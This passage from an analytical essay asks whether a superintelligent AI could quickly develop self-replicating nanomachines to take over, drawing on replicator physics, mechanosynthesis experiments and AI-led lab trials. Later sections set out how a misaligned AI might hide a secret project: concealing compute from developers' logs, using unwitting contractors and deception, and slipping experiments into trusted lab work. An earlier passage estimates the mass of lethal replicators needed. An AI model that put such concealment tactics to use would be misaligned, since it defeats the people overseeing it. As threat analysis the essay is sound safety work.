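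A carbon machine weighing one picogram would contain about 50 billion atoms. If its tools placed them in pairs, they would have to place about seven million pairs a second to finish a copy in an hour. This is fast but not absurd, since a rapidly growing *E. coli* cell has tens of thousands of ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, and each can add up to about 20 amino acids a second. The supply of carbon also looks adequate. A cubic metre of air holds about 0.2 grams of carbon as carbon dioxide, so each copy would use all the carbon in a cube of air less than a fifth of a millimetre wide.

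If making a kilogram of machines takes 100 million joules, making a one-picogram machine takes a ten-millionth of a joule. (Splitting carbon dioxide takes at least 33 million joules per kilogram of carbon.) A machine of that mass, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, would intercept about a billionth of a watt of midday sunlight. If it used a tenth of that, it would collect enough energy for a copy in about 17 minutes, so there would be enough energy for hourly doubling by day. These figures don't show whether a machine so small could contain everything it needs to use that energy.

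Waste heat is a more serious limit on the most extreme scenario, in which replicators consume every living thing. In 2000, Freitas used the same figure of 100 million joules per kilogram to estimate that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take around 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster replicators would give off more heat, so people would notice them sooner.

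A rough calculation supports him. Living things contain about 10^15 kilograms of dry matter, so converting it all would release 10^23 joules. Over 20 months, this comes to about 3.7 watts for every square metre of the Earth's surface, about the same as the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The full warming would take much longer than 20 months to arrive, but satellites and thermometers would record highly abnormal heating well before the conversion finished.

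The heat released by self-replication would protect people from machines designed to kill them much less than it would protect the biosphere from being eaten. If a milligram of machines could kill a person, eight tonnes could kill everyone. Making that much would release about as much energy as a large power station produces in 13 minutes. Machines that ran on sunlight would add even less heat overall, because most of that light would have warmed the ground anyway.

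The attacker's difficulty would be getting the machines into people. If only one machine in a million entered a person, the attacker would need eight million tonnes of them. Spread through the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere, they would number about 1.6 million per cubic metre. Their heat would still be hard to detect, but anyone who looked at an air filter under a good microscope could find them. Freitas may therefore be right that vigilant monitoring would catch the replicators early, as long as somebody is checking air filters rather than relying on heat.

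### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued that Drexler's machines could never work. Their debate, which ended with a published exchange of letters in 2003, centered on two objections.

Smalley called his first objection "fat fingers". A chemical reaction involves several atoms that all affect one another, so he thought a machine would need a separate finger to control each one. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so there would not be room for them all. He called his other objection "sticky fingers". A finger has to bond to a reactive atom to pick it up, and may then be unable to let go.

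Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article written for people interested in cryonics, explains his view that a tool would carry a reactive group already bonded to it. The tool's shape and path would determine which reaction happened, so it would not need to grip every atom. Drexler also pointed to enzymes and ribosomes, which position molecules and join them reliably without fingers.

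Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But he replied that enzymes work in water, and chemistry in water cannot produce most of the hard materials that Drexler wanted. Drexler answered that biology shows only that positional chemistry works, and that his factories would use neither enzymes nor water. This was a fair reply to the claim that positional chemistry is impossible, but it meant that Drexler could no longer use biology, his best evidence, to support making hard materials without water. No organism builds diamond in a vacuum, so only calculations supported that part of the proposal.

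A committee of the US National Research Council considered the question in 2006, in a review that Congress had ordered. In the passages that the Nanofactory Collaboration quotes, the committee said that self-assembling molecules could make simple materials and devices. It doubted that simple self-assembly could make complicated ones, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of parts. For more ambitious systems, it said that nobody could reliably predict the speed, the error rate or the range of possible reactions. The committee knew of no experiments that would settle the matter and recommended doing some.

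The Collaboration treats the committee's findings as encouragement, which is partly right. The committee found no law of physics that rules out molecular manufacturing, but it did not accept theoretical calculations as proof. This is a problem for any argument that uses the same calculations as a lower bound.

### Whether diamond would beat protein

Yudkowsky often explains the danger by saying that "static cling" holds living cells together, while covalent bonds would hold together the machines he imagines, so the machines could tear cells apart. Titotal objected that the chemistry is wrong. A protein is a long chain with a covalent backbone, and the weaker forces mainly keep the chain folded. Moderate heat can unfold a protein, which often refolds when it cools.

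Yudkowsky replied that his explanation was for people who don't know chemistry. He wanted to convey that molecular machines could be much stronger and pack in much more energy than living cells, and that evolution could not reach such designs. Evolution works by small mutations, and he thinks these lead much more easily from one weakly bonded structure to another than to a strongly bonded one. He added that evolution has great difficulty producing freely rotating wheels.

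Titotal agrees that machines with only covalent bonds would be tougher than proteins if they worked. But he doubts that they would work, partly because they would be too stiff. An enzyme's softness is useful because it lets the enzyme change shape as it grips a molecule, alters it and releases it. The wheel is also a poor example for Yudkowsky's purpose, because rotating parts evolved long ago at the molecular scale. Many bacteria swim with a rotating motor, and nearly all cells make their main energy-carrying molecule with an enzyme that rotates.

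Toughness would still be useful in a weapon. White blood cells destroy bacteria with enzymes and corrosive chemicals, which would do little to diamond. Immune cells often fail to break down or remove asbestos fibres, which are stiff and inert like diamond, although asbestos takes decades to kill and doesn't reproduce.

Critics with a knowledge of chemistry have more specific objections to a diamond replicator that lives in the open.

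- The chemicals for adding carbon to diamond are so reactive that water, air or an enzyme would spoil them, so the work has to happen in a vacuum or something equally inert.
- A machine that takes in material from outside would keep letting gas into its vacuum, and pumping the gas out again would use a lot of energy.
- Without liquid between them, small moving parts tend to stick together.
- Diamond is very hard to take apart at low temperatures, so a machine with a solid diamond shell would have trouble letting its offspring out.

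Defenders reply that these objections assume a bad design. A machine might have a dry compartment for difficult reactions and a wet one for everything else, and send power between them as electricity or through a turning shaft. Biological machinery could do most of the growing, while dry machinery made computers and other things that cells can't make, and a shell could have doors. Each answer is reasonable, but each adds parts to a machine the size of a bacterium, and the machine has to copy those parts too. The objections are much weaker against a nanofactory on a desk, where the pumps can be as large as necessary.

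Living cells, such as the algae that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, prove that some tiny replicators work, but they don't show that a better kind is possible and may suggest the opposite. Evolution has had more than three billion years to improve the cell, and organisms that could use stiff materials often do. Algae called diatoms build shells of silica, and molluscs build theirs from calcium carbonate. A critic can say that if a harder shell or a rigid internal arm would have helped a microbe to spread, some microbe would probably have one.

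Evolution has certainly missed some things, but this is weak evidence that engineers could beat a cell at everything at once. They have beaten organisms at many separate tasks with machines that don't have to reproduce. Crops store only 1 or 2 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, for example, while an ordinary solar panel converts more than 20 per cent, but a panel can't copy itself and has to be made by an industry with mines, furnaces and a workforce. Mirror-image bacteria, made from reversed versions of life's usual molecules, may be another design that evolution never tried, though a mirror cell would probably be no more capable than a normal one and would mainly be harder for immune systems to recognise.

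In the comments on his essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal (2023) agrees with Kokotajlo that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria could very probably exist, but is much more doubtful than Kokotajlo that it could be diamondoid.

### Ten months on diamond

Attempts to test Drexler's ideas began with simulations. In a 2004 paper listed by the Nanofactory Collaboration, David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool that would place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool was a small carbon cage with two germanium or silicon atoms at its corners, which held the carbon pair.

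Titotal, who simulates materials professionally, compares the task to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away. In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded easily to the diamond because this lowered the energy by about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away without the pair took about 5 electronvolts, but pulling the pair off with it took less, so the carbon tended to come back with the tool. The germanium version of the tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and the silicon version failed every time.

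Two loaded tools would also fuse if they touched, and a loaded tool that brushed against the side of another would pull hydrogen off it and become useless. A factory would therefore have to keep all the tools apart.

A larger simulation in 2006 gave a much better result. According to the Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the simulation took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, and the germanium tool placed the carbon successfully both at room temperature and at 80 degrees above absolute zero. Titotal finds it odd that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time. One of his readers suggested that the earlier study had neglected the energy of the atoms' vibrations, which could change the favoured outcome. An experiment was needed to settle the disagreement between the two simulations.

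Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, agreed to try. In a 2004 debate he had called even this simplest reaction nearly impossible in practice, but he approved of testing it. His project began in 2008 with about $3 million for five years. After ten months on diamond, his group had only a few images of the surface, all too poor to show whether an atom had moved.

Moriarty told titotal that the trouble was mostly practical. The end of a microscope's probe often loses its shape when it touches something. On silicon, researchers can restore it with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so they have to move the probe to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Clean, flat diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, while silicon only needs heating to about 1,200°C. The group turned to silicon and did much better. It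 used a probe to flip a tiny mechanical switch on the surface, but had not yet deposited any atoms.

The Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to master mechanosynthesis, programmable assembly and large-scale parallel assembly by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. By 2023 it had not placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Lack of money explains part of the delay. The group had based its schedule on funding of $1 million to $5 million a year, but it values the time and equipment it received at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010.

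Other forecasts were worse. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated that molecular nanotechnology would arrive in 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. These mistakes don't show that the technology is impossible. But calculations about the ideal tool don't include Moriarty's problem with blunt probes, and turning a sound design into a working machine may raise many more problems like it.

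### Carbon on silicon

In 2023 titotal called this line of research "fairly dead", but said a new technique might revive it. A technique from CBN Nano Technologies, a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company, has since done so. Freitas and Merkle are among the subsidiary's researchers. In *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, Wang traces the work to a secretive start-up founded by 2009 and reports that the Canadian government agreed to contribute $40 million. Wang was an early investor, so his estimate that the company has met 60 to 70 per cent of the early requirements for a molecular workstation deserves some caution.

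An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal needle just above a surface and measures a tiny current across the gap. Nobody knows exactly which atoms are at the end of the needle, and they can change during an experiment. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses this arrangement. The moving probe ends in a flat patch of silicon, and tall molecules of known structure stand on the surface below and serve as the needles. Each molecule can both image the silicon above it and react with it. When one is used up, the researchers move the probe to another.

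The molecule's cage-shaped core is diamondoid in the chemists' sense, except that germanium replaces one carbon atom. Three legs attach it to the surface, and two carbon atoms with a protective iodine atom stick up from the top. A voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon highly reactive. The researchers then switch off the voltage and bring the two sides together in small steps, so motion alone drives the reaction.

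In their first test, the carbon pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off the silicon. The company published two more papers in 2026. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing carbon pairs on hydrogen-coated silicon, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes work on bare silicon.

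| Operation | Successes | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four carbon atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
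| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The difference between 54 and 93 per cent bears directly on Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. When the tool withdraws, either the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, which leaves the carbon on the silicon, or the bond between carbon and silicon breaks, which returns the carbon to the tool, or the silicon atom comes away from its neighbours. The third outcome was common on bare silicon, so the tool often removed a silicon atom when it should have deposited two carbon atoms.

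Cowie and colleagues solved this by coating the silicon with hydrogen and removing the hydrogen from just two positions, which gave the carbon a place to attach at each end. The coated silicon also held its atoms more firmly. Blue and colleagues took the opposite approach and made a tool for removing silicon. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium with carbon, which strengthened the tool's own bond from about 5.2 to 5.5 electronvolts. The new tool never left its carbon behind. Smalley was right that a tool may not release the atoms it carries, but chemists can evidently influence which bond breaks. *Mechanosynthesis* reasonably counts this as support for Drexler.

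Theory was useful but imperfect. The calculated energies for the original tool suggested that the carbon would come back with the tool, because its bond with germanium was very slightly stronger than its bond with silicon. But at prepared sites the carbon nearly always stayed on the silicon. The energies were too close to predict the outcome from, so the researchers had to test it by experiment.

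The results are still a very long way from a machine. The largest pattern in Cowie and colleagues' paper is an X of nine carbon pairs, and the longest chain has four atoms. The four-step sequence that makes two such chains side by side would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. If each step succeeded 93 per cent of the time, 100 steps in a row would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. A one-picogram machine would need about 25 billion placements, and to have an even chance of making no mistakes, the error rate would have to be around one in 36 billion. Removing silicon worked in all 163 trials, but that is too few to rule out a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

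A real factory could tolerate some mistakes by building small parts, testing them and throwing the bad ones away. With one error in 10,000 placements, about 90 per cent of parts that needed 1,000 placements would be perfect. Cells also check and repair their DNA as they copy it. Blue and colleagues made a simple repair by removing a stray silicon atom that an operation had left on the surface. But they had to find the atom in an image first, and a factory would need to make such checks millions of times a second.

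Most of the experiments took place in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero, though the tool for removing silicon also worked at 77 degrees. The carbon was on silicon, so Moriarty's difficulty with diamond remains. The researchers made the tools with ordinary chemistry. Each tool transfers its load once, and nobody has shown a way to reload it in place. In 2007 the Nanofactory Collaboration finished calculations for nine tools and 65 reaction sequences that could make diamond, reload the tools and build more of them, but the experiments cover only a few operations of this kind. The researchers identify their products by comparing microscope images with simulations, and *Mechanosynthesis* lists replication by an independent laboratory as still to come.

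Other groups are automating similar work. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. This could speed up a slow process, but arranging molecules in a pattern is a different task from building a machine that copies itself.

### Starting from proteins and DNA

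Yudkowsky's superintelligence begins with proteins in a beaker rather than a cryogenic microscope, and researchers have already had some success building with biological molecules. In DNA origami, they design strands that fold themselves into cubes, flasks and other shapes. Titotal describes a DNA device that attacked tumours in mice, and considers this area more promising than diamond-based nanotechnology. In 2023 a group at New York University reported DNA devices that fold and join pieces of DNA into copies of themselves, though the researchers have to supply the pieces ready-made and drive the process with changes of temperature and ultraviolet light.

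The difficult step is getting from this machinery to the diamond kind. Proteins are a few hundred times less stiff than diamond, so by the formula for thermal shaking, a protein arm would wobble roughly 15 to 20 times as much as a diamond arm of the same shape. It would also have to work in water, which would destroy the reactive carbon on the company's tools. Titotal asks why a wobbly biological arm would hold such a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. A superintelligence might go through intermediate materials, each a little stiffer and drier than the last, as Drexler suggested. It could start with mineral-building proteins like those in diatoms, but these lay down silica in bulk and don't place individual atoms.

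## How quickly an AI could develop a new technology

Each step from proteins to stiffer and drier materials would need experiments. An AI might design the next material in an afternoon and then wait weeks to learn whether it holds together. This wait is the experimental bottleneck, the part of a research project that faster thinking can't speed up because it depends on physical tests.

Suppose a project would take people ten years, seven of thinking and three of experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in about two and a half days, but the project would still take about three years. Thinking a million times faster would save less than three more days. If better theory also let the AI skip 90% of the experiments, the project would take about four months.

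In general, a project that takes people *A* years of thinking and *B* years of experiments takes an AI

*A*/*s* + *B*/*r* years,

where the AI thinks *s* times faster and spends *r* times less time on experiments. Once *s* is large, the first term hardly matters. The crux is therefore *r*, which depends on how many experiments intelligence can replace. A government that would miss a four-month project might well notice one that lasted three years.

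### The case for few experiments

Yudkowsky argues for a very large *r* in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to flicker in a code, one bit per second, and after about six weeks people have received a picture of about four million bits. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals. By the third, physicists have worked out much of the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants are apparently running ours as a simulation. Humanity eventually persuades the aliens to let it onto their internet, then builds nanomachines by paying an alien to mix some vials, much as the superintelligence does in *AGI ruin*. The escape takes half a billion years of human time, which is three days for the aliens.

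The humans in the story stand for an AI, and they think about 60 billion times faster than their captors. Yudkowsky uses the story to argue that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He says a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that one bit of evidence can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But 20 bits could pick out one possibility from about a million, and a webcam frame contains far more than 20 bits.

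The bits also have to be relevant to the hypothesis being tested. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory of gravity differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, while an image 1,000 pixels high shows the apple's position to about one part in 1,000. A superintelligence could think of relativity while watching the apple, but it would need other evidence to find out whether the theory was true. Many hypotheses fit any small set of observations, and experiments are mostly useful for choosing between them.

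An AI that had read the scientific literature could start from known physics, but it would still need to know which of its designs would fail for reasons nobody had foreseen. Whether it could know this is the most important question here, and Yudkowsky assumes that it could, since the contents of the vials in his story work the first time.

Protein structure prediction is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Finding a protein's folded shape by experiment often took months or years. According to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), in 2021 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold solved the half-century-old problem of predicting it. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could do this, and he says he hears the objection less often now. AlphaFold succeeded without simulating the physics of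 folding, and it has spared biologists many experiments.

AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over about fifty years. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis, where published work covers a few hundred operations of a few types. An AI would have to create most of the data itself or find a field where people had already collected it.

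The AI could also run many tests at once. Suppose the three years of experiments in the ten-year project consist of 156 week-long tests. If the AI can plan them all in advance, it can finish them in a week with 156 laboratory benches. If each test depends on the result of the last, extra benches save no time. If the tests run in twelve rounds of 13, with each round depending on the results of the previous one, the AI would need twelve weeks with 13 benches.

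An AI can reduce the number of rounds by testing more combinations in each, but the number of tests rises steeply. If every round is a choice among ten options, combining two rounds into one takes 100 tests, and combining six takes a million. Biologists can sometimes run that many, because one test tube can hold millions of different molecules, but nobody can run a million low-temperature microscopes. Testing in parallel is therefore likely to help much more with proteins than with diamond.

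### Equations that are too hard to solve

Titotal thinks theory will never replace experiments in nanotechnology. The equations that govern atoms are well known, but solving them exactly is far too difficult for anything except small molecules.

Because electrons repel one another, an exact calculation has to consider every way of distributing them among the available orbitals, the states that electrons can occupy. The ten electrons in a water molecule can be arranged in 20 orbitals in about 240 million ways. Doubling the number of electrons and orbitals raises this to about 7 × 10^17, and doubling them again raises it to about 10^37. A computer 1,000 times faster can therefore handle only a slightly larger molecule, while a machine the size of a bacterium would contain tens of billions of atoms.

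Chemists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the density of electrons at each point in space. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so simulating ten times as many atoms takes about 1,000 times as long. Titotal says that high-quality simulations can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer.

Approximate calculations also need checking. The speed of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy needed to start it, so at room temperature an error of 0.1 electronvolts in that energy changes the predicted speed about fiftyfold. Common versions of density functional theory often have larger errors than that. A chemist who suspects an error needs either an experiment or a calculation that takes much more computing power. In mechanosynthesis, calculations have already pointed to the wrong result for one of the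 tools that later worked.

Engineers don't need exact answers, which weakens this argument. If a design favours the right reaction by one electronvolt, a calculation error of 0.2 electronvolts doesn't change which reaction is predicted. An AI could search through millions of designs and keep those with wide margins, or learn to predict the results directly, as AlphaFold does. But a self-copying machine needs a complete set of operations that work together, and nobody knows whether designs with wide margins exist for all of them.

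Laboratory faults are harder to avoid by calculation. Titotal writes that much of practical engineering is working out what went wrong with the last experiment, such as a colleague accidentally contaminating the samples. A simulation of the molecules would not include that contamination, or the blunt probes that troubled Moriarty's group. An AI with good cameras and sensors might find such faults sooner than people do, but it would still have to run the experiment, see it fail and try again.

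An AI can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute, by titotal's estimate, but running 100,000 experiments at one a day would take 274 years.

### Designing proteins in two days

The best recent measurements of how far AI can reduce testing come from protein design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a trial in which the company asked two versions of its AI model, Claude, to design small proteins that stick to particular target proteins. Many medicines work this way. Claude chose where on each target the protein should attach, ran specialised design programs written by other people, and picked the most promising results. Human supervisors approved access requests and kept the computers running, but gave no scientific advice after the first prompt.

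Two outside firms then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. When Claude worked on all the targets together for 48 hours, 22.6 per cent of one version's designs worked and 26.7 per cent of the other's. The second version's success rate was 35.1 per cent when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic says a typical success rate is 10 to 15 per cent.

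To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one working protein, a designer with a 12 per cent success rate needs to test about 18 designs, and one with a 35 per cent success rate needs six. The higher rate therefore reduces the number of tests only threefold, and this saves more money than time, because a laboratory can test 18 designs together about as quickly as six. The big saving in time came at the design stage, where a specialist would have needed weeks or months per target, but testing still takes weeks.

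Parallel testing can make up for a modest success rate. Suppose a machine needs 20 new parts and each design has a 35 per cent chance of working. Testing one design per part would give a complete set less than once in a billion attempts. Testing 30 per part would almost certainly give a complete set if failures were independent, but in this trial they were not. For one target, the firms could not confirm that any of the 90 designs worked, while for another as many as 90 per cent did. The generally weaker version of Claude succeeded on a target where several expert groups had struggled, while the stronger version failed, and Anthropic does not know why.

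The company chose the targets and published its own results, and it plans further measurements to confirm them. Sticking to a target is also much simpler than building something. Even so, the new proteins worked in a test tube after two days of computer time, and the first stage of Yudkowsky's plan requires repeating that kind of result many times.

Anthropic also had Claude analyse a chemical sample from a contract laboratory, using only the instruments' raw files. Each instrument run takes a few minutes. Claude returned its results within 23 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4 per cent, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mainly because its chemists had other work to do. So some of what people count as experimental time is spent waiting for somebody to look at the data, and AI can remove that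 wait. The three years of experiments in the ten-year project would probably include a good deal of such waiting.

### Laboratories with fewer people

Robots could remove more of the delay by doing the physical work quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory spent 17 days mixing powders, heating them and examining the results with X-rays. Its designers reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the materials was new, largely because the lab's software had mistaken disordered versions of known compounds for new ones.

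In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks reported a larger trial, in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The robots tested about 36,000 mixtures in a few rounds, and the best one cut the cost of making one test protein by about 40 per cent. People still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures.

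Both laboratories repeated one kind of test with small variations, which suits robots very well. Developing a new technology keeps requiring kinds of tests that nobody has done before, and someone has to build or adapt the equipment for each. These trials are evidence that robots can greatly reduce the labour needed for routine experiments, but they are weaker evidence of how many people a project would need when its methods changed every month.

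### An enzyme system and a list of unsolved problems

Anthropic's biology laboratory announced its first result in September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude discovered the system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked it to search a huge database of DNA for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

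Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* reports that about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 enzymes, chose about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20. One copy noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, the gene for one enzyme sits beside a long row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that an expert would have needed weeks or months to choose the 20 candidates.

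The search took 21 hours, but nobody knows what the system does, and finding out will require laboratory work. Human scientists carried out all the experiments so far, and the first ones indicate that cells copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA. Other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. With CRISPR, twenty years passed between the first report of the repeats in 1987 and the experiment that showed what they were for. Biologists should be much quicker this time, since they now know what to look for.

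Claude's share of the discovery is disputed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims only that Claude appears to be the first to recognise other important features of the system, including the repeats and an additional protein. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a scientist at the University of Copenhagen objects that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. This doesn't prove that the 950 copies could see the team's research. If they could, the episode is weaker evidence that AI can make original discoveries, but it illustrates another way an AI could avoid experiments, by learning from those other people have already done.

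AI has advanced much faster in mathematics. Anthropic says that AI systems are now solving several of the hundreds of problems left unsolved by the mathematician Paul Erdős each month, including some that had been open for decades. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, so *B* in the formula is close to zero and faster thinking speeds up almost the whole project. When a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, often within minutes. An AI can therefore fail thousands of times a day and learn from each failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* likewise attributes slower progress in the life sciences to the expense of checking answers.

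Some of Erdős's problems had received little attention, so the rate of several a month may exaggerate the progress. But that isn't enough to explain such a large contrast with biology. The contrast suggests that the speed of a killer move depends heavily on its field. Breaking into computers is closer to mathematics than to nanotechnology, because the attacker can test attacks on a computer.

### The exchange between Kokotajlo and titotal

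In his 2023 essay, titotal guessed that a nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all. If experiments took the same share of that time as in the ten-year project, they would take 18 years. Much faster thinking would then shorten the work to about 18 years, and also cutting the experiments tenfold would shorten it to less than two.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that the current rate was irrelevant, and asked whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years. If they needed ten years or more, he thought they would probably have found a better way to take over the world by then.

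| Claim | Kokotajlo | Titotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
| A self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible in some material | About 95% | Above 95% |
| A million superintelligences would produce something like a nanofactory | About 50% | Probably not |
| They would produce one made of diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

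The agreement in the second row is partly superficial, because Kokotajlo had in mind a programmable machine dramatically better than ordinary life, while titotal said he had no idea how impressive the best possible machine would be. Kokotajlo's estimate for diamondoid falls from 80 per cent to 5 because he expects the theoretically best material to need far more work than one that is good enough. Yudkowsky later commented that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond that way.

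Both men call their numbers guesses. Kokotajlo calls his 50 per cent a wild guess and says that titotal's figures seem to have no better basis, while titotal says he isn't an experimentalist and can't see the future.

Kokotajlo gives a reason for not putting the probability close to zero. Nobody knows how many experiments, calculations or insights a nanofactory would take, so he spreads his estimate over many tenfold steps. Suppose the work required is equally likely to fall in any of the six steps between one and a million times what people have done so far. A project that could do 1,000 times as much would cover three of the six steps and have a 50 per cent chance of success. If it could do only ten times as much, because it had to stay hidden, its chance would be about 17 per cent. The range is itself a guess, and if it extended to a trillion times, the chance for a project that could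 do 1,000 times as much would fall to 25 per cent.

They also disagreed about what would slow the project down. Kokotajlo thought that insight would come easily to a million superintelligences, and was unsure whether the main limit would be experimental data or computing power. Titotal thought that experiments would limit a secret project. If it relied on people in a laboratory, it would move at their pace, and to do without them it would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years.

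Kokotajlo answered that people would do only the manual work while the AIs made all the decisions, and that an automated laboratory might take less than a year. Leaving decisions to the AIs would save time, since researchers spend much of theirs deciding what to do next. But manual work is also slow, and cells would grow and vacuum chambers would empty no faster than they do now.

Kokotajlo's answer also assumes that the superintelligences have an obedient nation of human servants. Titotal doubted that the superintelligences would all cooperate with one another, and expected some of the humans to warn the outside world. He also asked why AIs that could prevent this by controlling people's minds would need nanotechnology. This is a strong reply if the question is whether a weak party could win quickly, because a party that already controls a country is not weak. Kokotajlo may still be right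 about what a million superintelligences could build with a country's help.

### What a secret project would have to hide

Kokotajlo said he had never claimed the project would be secret, and that secrecy would probably make it significantly harder. An AI with little power would have to keep the project secret, because people could close the laboratory or switch off the AI's computers as soon as they understood what it was doing.

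An AI might find it fairly easy to hide the computing power it used for design work. Anthropic allowed each version of Claude up to 12,500 processor-hours for a two-day session on all the targets, equivalent to running about 260 advanced processors continuously. Large data centres have many thousands of these processors, and customers often rent hundreds for ordinary purposes. But somebody would have to pay for them, and the AI would have to keep its activity out of its developers' logs.

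Physical work leaves more traces. A protein project would need the kinds of equipment and supplies that thousands of biology laboratories buy, and firms that make DNA or proteins to order. A mechanosynthesis project would need microscopes that work in a very high vacuum at very low temperatures. Few companies make these, and specialists install and maintain them. Either project would need a building, a bank account, technicians, and somebody to sign the lease and answer inspectors' questions. Large-scale production would add deliveries, waste and noticeable electricity use.

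A small laboratory can attract very little attention. Anthropic formed its biology group in the spring of 2026, and The Indian Express says that Reuters reported only in September, days before the enzyme announcement, that the company had quietly set up a laboratory. The start-up behind the recent work on carbon and silicon operated for more than a decade before publishing its main results. But both had lawful owners and ordinary employees, and officials who asked about their work could have received a satisfactory answer.

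Much larger projects have stayed secret too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and most Americans learned of it only when the first bomb fell on Japan. But a government at war was protecting it, and spies still passed its designs to the Soviet Union. An AI would have no police or secrecy laws to protect its project and would have to rely on money and deception.

The length of the project matters as much as its size. Suppose 50 people know enough to be suspicious, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of alerting somebody who acts on the warning. A three-year project would stay secret about 5 per cent of the time, and a four-month project about 71 per cent. An AI that could replace most of its experiments would finish sooner, leaving its opponents less time to respond and less chance of finding out that they needed to.

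The AI could further lower the risk of discovery by dividing the work among contractors who each saw one harmless part. Yudkowsky's story relies on an accomplice who doesn't know what he is mixing. But people who don't know the purpose of an experiment are worse at noticing when something has gone wrong with it. The AI would have to find faults from a distance, using reports from workers who didn't know what to look for. Secrecy would therefore worsen the experimental bottleneck, because the project would need more rounds of testing.

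Titotal concludes that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project, "if we bother to look". This seems right for a newly escaped AI that needs to build its own equipment, but it is less convincing for an AI that people trust to run their laboratories. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment itself in future, with safeguards. A misaligned system in that position would have to hide only the purpose of a few experiments among thousands, not the building, the purchases or the staff. Inspectors would have to understand the work well enough to pick out those experiments.

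## Engineered disease, cyber attack and nuclear weapons

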